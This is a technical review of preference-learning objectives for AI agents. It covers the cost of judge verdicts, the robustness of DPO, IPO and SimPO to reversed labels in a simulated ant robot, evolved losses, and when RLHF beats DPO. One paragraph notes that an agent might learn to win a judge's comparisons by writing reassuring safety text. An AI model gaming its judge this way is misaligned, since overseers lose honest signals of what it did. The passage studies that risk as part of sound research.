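The evidence for choosing which pairs to show the judge is weaker when a neural network learns its own features. Christiano and colleagues got mixed results when they chose pairs by how much their networks disagreed about them. Disagreement is only a rough measure of how informative a verdict would be.

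### Cost, assumptions and evidence

| Method | Verdicts | Main assumptions | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOSAIC | 6 per group of 4 attempts | The judge is reliable on the agent's current attempts | Four language models, mostly one run each |
| Sign-SZPO | $N$ per update, times the number of judges | The better average wins more often, and batches are large enough to average out luck | Convergence proof, simulated robots and judges |
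| Dueling RL | 1 per round | Logistic link, known features | Proof only |
| PSPL | 1 per round | Logistic link, known features, rough knowledge of the rater | Proof with the problems above, small simulations, image generation |

MOSAIC's 80 recorded steps took 1,920 comparisons. At five minutes per pair of complete runs, a person would need 160 hours to judge them, so a language model is the practical judge. The robot tests of Sign-SZPO used 101,000 verdicts per run, which would take a person over 110 hours at four seconds each. *Dueling RL* and PSPL need the fewest verdicts per round but the most computation and the strongest assumptions.

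For a language-model agent, group comparisons are the most practical of these methods. They use the network's gradients, so each verdict affects the probability of every action in an attempt, whereas in Sign-SZPO a verdict shows only whether one random direction was better. Sign-SZPO suits small controllers, especially when the judge's link function is unknown and new attempts are easy to generate. Choosing pairs carefully is most useful when verdicts are scarce and a few known features describe the task well.

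New verdicts from the judge correct a reward model's errors but not the judge's own. MOSAIC's judge reads the agent's written safety checks along with its actions, so an agent might learn to win comparisons by writing reassuring text. The test with planted instructions guards against this in one part of the evaluation by using fixed rules to check what the agent did.

### When a fixed dataset is enough

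A fixed dataset is often enough if it covers the behaviour the agent should learn and training changes the policy only a little. It may also be the only option when new attempts are dangerous, or when the judges are experts who are available only once.

After training, a developer can have the judge compare a few hundred pairs of attempts from the new policy and check whether the reward model, or the score implied by a DPO policy, still predicts the verdicts. Accuracy alone can mislead, because a trained policy's attempts are often closer in quality, which makes the winner harder to predict. It is better to compare predicted win rates with actual ones. Attempts given an 80% chance of winning should win about 80% of the time. If they win much less often, the policy has probably moved beyond what the dataset can teach.

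A developer can apply this remedy without constant access to a judge. Agnihotri and colleagues note that developers of language models typically collect verdicts in fixed batches. The developer can add a batch of judged pairs from the latest policy, train again and repeat the check.

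## Comparing training objectives where the true reward is known

Researchers comparing training methods on language models usually need a second judge to decide which trained model is better, and that judge has its own biases. Simulated robots avoid this problem because the simulator computes the true return of every attempt. Researchers can train the agent on verdicts alone, then measure the finished policy's true return. The runs also take little compute to repeat, and researchers can corrupt the data in controlled ways, for example by reversing a known share of the verdicts.

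### An ant that must stop using one leg

Alfano and colleagues built such a test in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They started with a four-legged robot, the "ant", that had already learned to walk. They then added a large penalty for using its fourth leg, so it had to learn to walk without it. The old agent earns 1,700 on this new task, and a target agent trained on the true reward earns 3,900. The set-up resembles teaching a new style to a language model that can already write.

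The dataset has 1,280 pairs of attempts. Both attempts in a pair start from the same state and last 1,000 steps. In the clean version, each pair has one attempt from each agent. In the mixed version, either agent may produce either attempt, so about half the pairs compare an agent with itself. The remaining versions are copies of the clean one with 10%, 20% or 30% of the verdicts reversed.

The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model, but with returns this large it almost never errs when it compares the two agents, so the reversals account for almost all the noise. The paper defines rewards as numbers between 0 and 1, which would cap a 1,000-step return at 1,000, yet it reports returns of several thousand and mentions no rescaling. Modest rescaling would hardly matter, because dividing every return by 100 would still leave an average gap of 22 between the agents, and at that gap the judge errs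 about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. Alfano and colleagues also tried a judge who errs mostly on close pairs, and they report similar results without giving figures.

The comparison covered several losses, five of which are defined below. Here $h$ is the gap between the two attempts' log-ratios to the reference policy, as in the derivation of DPO, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the attempts' lengths.

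- Imitation raises the probability of the chosen attempt and ignores the rejected one: $-\ln \pi(\tau_w)$.
- DPO widens the gap, with less force as the gap grows: $-\ln \sigma(\beta h)$.
- IPO moves the gap towards a fixed target: $\big(h - \tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$.
- ORPO adds a comparison of odds to imitation: $-\ln \pi(\tau_w) - \lambda \ln \sigma\big(\ln \tfrac{\pi(\tau_w)}{1-\pi(\tau_w)} - \ln \tfrac{\pi(\tau_l)}{1-\pi(\tau_l)}\big)$.
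- SimPO compares the average log-probability per step, without a reference policy, and subtracts a target margin $\gamma$: $-\ln \sigma\big(\tfrac{\beta}{T_w} \ln \pi(\tau_w) - \tfrac{\beta}{T_l} \ln \pi(\tau_l) - \gamma\big)$.

The table shows the average true return of 25 trained agents.

| Method | Clean | Mixed quality | 10% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 3,287 | 2,344 | 2,733 | 2,049 |
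| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| IPO | 3,618 | 2,937 | 3,162 | 1,133 |
| ORPO | 3,087 | 2,500 | 2,841 | 1,953 |
| SimPO | 3,683 | 3,117 | 2,314 | −3,828 |

SimPO has the highest averages on clean and mixed data, though its lead over IPO is within the margin of error. The ranking flips when some verdicts are reversed. With 20% reversed, SimPO's return falls to 118, and with 30% it is far below zero, while imitation still earns a higher return than the old agent. None of the five objectives reaches the target agent's return of 3,900 on any dataset.

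A policy that learned the preference in reverse would walk like the old agent and earn 1,700. A return of −3,828 therefore means that the ant does things neither agent did. The likely cause is that training shifts probability to behaviour outside the dataset, as also happens under DPO. SimPO's loss has no reference policy or imitation term to oppose this shift.

Imitation only raises the probability of recorded attempts, which limits the damage. With 30% of verdicts reversed, the attempts it copies have an average return of about 3,240, but the trained policy reaches only 2,049, perhaps because it chooses actions one step at a time and mixes the two gaits. Imitation also does badly on mixed data, where about a quarter of the chosen attempts come from the old agent.

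Results differed on a second robot, the one-legged Hopper, which Alfano and colleagues trained from scratch on 5,120 pairs made by an expert that earns 2,100 and a poor agent that earns 900. With 10% of verdicts reversed, SimPO earned 1,794 and ORPO 1,710, but DPO fell to 693 and IPO to 739. SimPO's collapse on the ant therefore does not hold in general. The results on mixed data agree better across the two robots, with IPO (1,606) and SimPO (1,460) well ahead of ORPO (1,039), although DPO earned only 458.

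The ant study has two limitations. The researchers tuned each method separately for each dataset and reported the best settings. A developer who can't measure the true return couldn't choose settings the same way. The paper is also inconsistent about SimPO. In the training description, ten passes of imitation precede SimPO's two passes, but the discussion attributes SimPO's fragility to the lack of an imitation phase.

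### Why reversed verdicts do so much damage

DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose verdicts contradict the policy's current preference. Suppose the policy already favours the better attempts by a margin of 3. A correctly judged pair has a weight of 0.05, and a pair with a reversed verdict has a weight of 0.95. If 30% of verdicts are reversed, the reversed pairs have more than eight times the total weight of the correct ones. The two totals are equal at a margin of 0.85, so training settles there even though the true gap is much larger.

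If the developer knows the share $\varepsilon$ of reversed verdicts, a correction called rDPO can remove this effect on average. With $\ell(m) = -\ln \sigma(m)$ for the usual loss at margin $m$, the corrected loss, which *One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) uses as a baseline, is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

When the corrected loss is averaged over correct and reversed verdicts, the terms for the wrong order cancel and leave $\ell(m)$ for the right one. The correction makes training more variable because the weights on its two terms grow in size with $\varepsilon$, from 1.75 and −0.75 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ to 5.5 and −4.5 at $\varepsilon = 0.45$. When each pair has only one verdict, the corrected loss has no lower limit, and a large network can keep reducing it by fitting every verdict, including the wrong ones, so the developer still has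 to stop training early.

Language models seem to tolerate reversals better than the ant does. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SimPO averaged 24.9 on benchmarks with 10% of labels reversed and 23.1 with 20%. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) found, however, that DPO's win rate dropped markedly as reversals rose to 40%, and that a method guided by an outside reward model was the most robust. That reward model did not depend on the reversed labels, so the method had information the others lacked.

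*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates during training how likely each verdict is to be correct, reversed or really a tie, and weights the pair accordingly. It needs no outside model. In tests on a small language model with 5% to 30% of labels reversed, it beat the other methods at every rate.

### Evolving a loss

Since the simulator gives the true return, a program can also search for better losses. Alfano and colleagues defined a family to search, called mirror preference optimisation, by replacing the KL penalty in the derivation of DPO with a Bregman divergence. For a convex function $F$, this is the distance between $F$ and its tangent:

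$$D_F(x, y) = F(x) - F(y) - \langle \nabla F(y),\, x - y \rangle$$

If $F$ is the negative entropy, the divergence is the KL divergence, and if $F$ is the sum of squares, it is the squared Euclidean distance. Each suitable $F$ corresponds to an increasing function $f$ that takes the place of the logarithm in DPO's implied score:

$$r(\tau) = \beta f\big(\pi^\star(\tau)\big) - \beta f\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\big) + c(s_0)$$

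Adding an imitation term and dropping the reference policy gives a one-stage objective to maximise:

$$\psi\big(\pi(\tau_w)\big) + \lambda\, g\big(f(\pi(\tau_w)) - f(\pi(\tau_l))\big)$$

Here $\psi$ and $g$ are also increasing functions. ORPO is the case where $\psi$ is the logarithm, $f$ the log-odds and $g$ the logarithm of $\sigma$.

The search represented these functions with small neural networks and improved them by an evolution strategy:

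1. Draw 128 random changes to the networks' parameters, and both add and subtract each one to get 256 losses.
2. Train one agent with each loss on the preference dataset.
3. Measure each agent's true return over 100 attempts.
4. Move the parameters towards the changes that produced better agents, and repeat.

The ant search ran for 256 rounds, so evolving one loss meant training about 65,000 agents. Agents trained with the best loss for noisy data, which evolved with 30% of verdicts reversed, earned 3,931 on clean data, 3,244 on mixed data and 3,417 with 30% reversed. The evolved losses relied far more on the true return than the hand-designed ones, which used it only for tuning. Some of them were also very specialised. Agents trained with one that evolved on mixed data earned −3,967 with 30% of verdicts reversed.

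When Alfano and colleagues fixed $g$ as the logarithm of $\sigma$, the one-stage search always produced an objective that adds imitation to a DPO-like term with no reference policy. This is close to an existing method called CPO. The search put little weight on imitation for noisy data and more for mixed data, which is the opposite of what the hand-designed methods suggest.

The larger gains came from letting $g$ evolve as well. DPO's updates shrink once the chosen attempt is ahead, but the evolved losses' updates grew with the lead. When the chosen attempt was behind, the loss evolved on noisy data did little except imitate. This fits the earlier arithmetic, because once the policy is mostly right, many of the pairs that contradict it have reversed verdicts. Results from a simple hand-made loss without saturation support part of the explanation. Policies trained with it earned 3,617 with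 10% of verdicts reversed, more than with any of the five methods in the table, but only 1,569 with 30% reversed.

### What carried over to language models

The evolved losses with a learned $g$ did poorly on language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, because the ant task's dataset covers the task well, while language data covers only a tiny share of possible replies. The search also shaped these functions only over the narrow range of probabilities that occurred in the ant task.

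The researchers therefore carried over the general lessons instead of the formulas. Their new method starts with imitation and shifts weight $\alpha$ to SimPO's loss as the fraction $t$ of training completed rises from 0 to 1. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one of them on two datasets, and had another language model compare the models' replies with GPT-4's.

| Method | Ant, clean | Ant, mixed | Ant, 30% reversed | Win rates of the language models |
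|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = t$ | 3,577 | 2,730 | 1,971 | 31.5%, 34.2%, 39.6% |
| $\alpha = t^2$ | 3,625 | 3,088 | 1,988 | 27.8%, 33.4%, 36.6% |
| $\alpha = \sigma(20(t - 0.75))$, a late switch | 3,352 | 2,256 | 1,923 | 35.4%, 39.4%, 41.6% |
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 1,519 | 30.7%, 37.9%, 32.8% |

The idea of moving from imitation to comparison carried over from the ant to language models, but the best schedule did not. On every language-model test, the three schedules ranked in the reverse of their order on the ant. After a correction for reply length, the late switch led DPO by only about one point on two tests and trailed it by two on the third.

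The individual components also had mixed results. Adding an imitation term to SimPO raised the win rate from 27.5% to 35.1% on one dataset and made no difference on the other. A larger target margin helped only on the dataset where the imitation term made no difference.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) gives another reason not to expect much from a new loss. In 100 training runs, none of 20 DPO variants beat ordinary DPO, and only SimPO differed significantly, scoring 11.5 points lower. Yet SimPO ranked last on models with 1.5 billion parameters and first on models with 7 billion. The paper estimates that the choice of loss is worth about 1 percentage point, training online instead of offline about 9, and model size about 50. These gaps come mostly from one set of school mathematics problems, and on a harder set the methods scored within 0.54 points of each other.

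### When learning a reward first makes a difference

The ant study did not test standard RLHF. In theory, RLHF's step of training a reward model can be unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that, for any amount of data, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same scores, training finds the exact optimum, and the network can represent the ideal policy. A reward model also can't contain more information about the judge than the verdicts it learned from.

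In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) work out what happens with unlimited data when one of the networks is too limited.

| | Policy network can represent the best policy | Policy network cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Equal | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model cannot | DPO is at least as good | Either can win |

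When the model can't represent the optimal policy, DPO suffers more than RLHF because it fits the judge's verdicts, while RLHF searches for the highest-scoring policy that the model can represent. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example in which DPO lowers the true reward, even with unlimited verdicts from a perfect Bradley–Terry judge.

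In the delivery robot version of the example, the robot has three possible attempts, with three, two and one deliveries, and the reference policy makes them equally often. The policy has one adjustable number $w$ and makes the attempts with probabilities proportional to $e^{-w}$, $e^{w}$ and 1. Suppose nearly all the pairs compare two deliveries with one. With $\beta = 1$, DPO then fits that gap by setting $w$ to about 1. The robot makes two deliveries about two thirds of the time but three only 9% of the time, and its expected return falls from 2 to 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model sets $w$ to about −1, which raises the expected return to 2.42. If most pairs had compared three deliveries with two, DPO would also have raised the expected return.

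Gopalan and colleagues repair DPO by adding a free number to each attempt's score during training. A constraint keeps these numbers from changing which small policy update is best, so they account only for the part of the reward that the policy can't express. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on general preference data answered 39% of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 27% after DPO and 25% before training.

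The methods can also perform differently when data is limited. In a constructed two-word task, Shi and colleagues assume that the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ pairs, the squared error of the fitted reward then shrinks roughly as $k \ln d / n$, while DPO's error shrinks only as $d/n$. DPO does worse because its policy must also represent the expected value of what comes next, which can depend on all the features. If 5% of 4,096 features matter, DPO's error is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. Achieving the faster rate requires searching over sets of features, which is impractical at this size. The guarantee for a practical substitute is too weak to show an advantage over DPO at the dataset sizes where the theorem applies.

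Their experiments on a language model with 774 million parameters agree with the theory. With 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model predicted preferences better than the score implied by a DPO policy, and the gap was wider with fewer pairs. RLHF also did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers, but worse when they weakened the reward model instead.

*Binary Reward Labeling* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared a fitted reward model with a direct method on nine datasets from simulated robots. It kept rewards between −1 and 1 and used 20-step clips, so its Bradley–Terry judge sometimes chose the worse of two similar clips. The reward model did better on six datasets and scored 506 in total, against 351 for the direct method and 765 for training on the true reward. A cruder approach scored 587 by giving every step of a chosen clip a reward of 1 and every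 step of a rejected clip −1, then running a standard offline algorithm on those rewards. Making the reward model more accurate may not help much either. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), reward models that differed clearly in how well they predicted verdicts led to similar policies across 12 simulated tasks.

### What fresh attempts add

To find out why RLHF's combination of a reward model and new attempts works, Swamy and colleagues trained models to summarise forum posts. The online and offline conditions used DPO's loss, the same starting model and the same human verdicts. In the online condition, a reward model fitted to those verdicts ranked 25 new summaries per post, and the policy was trained on the best and worst. The online policy's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, even though no judge supplied new verdicts.

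Nearly tripling the number of posts barely helped, so more training data was not the explanation. The researchers propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer verdicts to learn judging than to learn writing. In a maze, for example, recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

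If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. It nearly did for two-word summaries, where the gain was about 1 point. It vanished completely when the score was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, which a reward model could predict only by memorising the references. These are good tests, though they cover only summarising and small models. The gap should also close with enough verdicts, but the dataset was too small to show that.

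Training on new attempts also reduces what the dataset has to cover. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem that offline methods such as DPO need data covering everything the policy might come to favour, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only good behaviour. They describe a hybrid that keeps DPO's loss on the old pairs but measures the KL penalty on the policy's own new attempts, which don't need to be judged. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier results in which such a penalty closed only part of the gap between offline and online methods.

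Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can remain worse than RLHF when the policy network is too limited, even with fresh data from a sampling scheme designed to make the two objectives agree. When the reward model and the policy are equally limited, however, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO because it concentrates on the attempts that the current policy makes.

### Choosing an objective for a dataset

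| State of the data | Reasonable choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct verdicts, good attempts against poor ones | DPO or IPO | One study, two robots; ordinary DPO also held its own against 20 variants in one language-model study |
| Many pairs with two attempts of similar quality | IPO or SimPO, not imitation alone | One study, two robots |
| Ten per cent or more of verdicts wrong | Correct or reweight the verdicts, and keep an imitation term | Several studies show the harm to DPO; the case for the imitation term rests on one |
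| Few pairs, and quality is easier to judge than to produce | Reward model first | Two studies, small language models |
| Small or mostly frozen policy network | Reward model first | Two theoretical papers, one small experiment |
| Reward model much weaker than the policy | DPO | One study, theory and a small experiment |
| New attempts are cheap and safe | Online training, with a reward model or the judge | Several studies |

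A developer can estimate the share of wrong verdicts in the dataset by checking a random sample against trusted verdicts. The developer should also count how often the dataset compares the best attempts with each other, because a small policy trained by DPO can get worse when those comparisons are rare.
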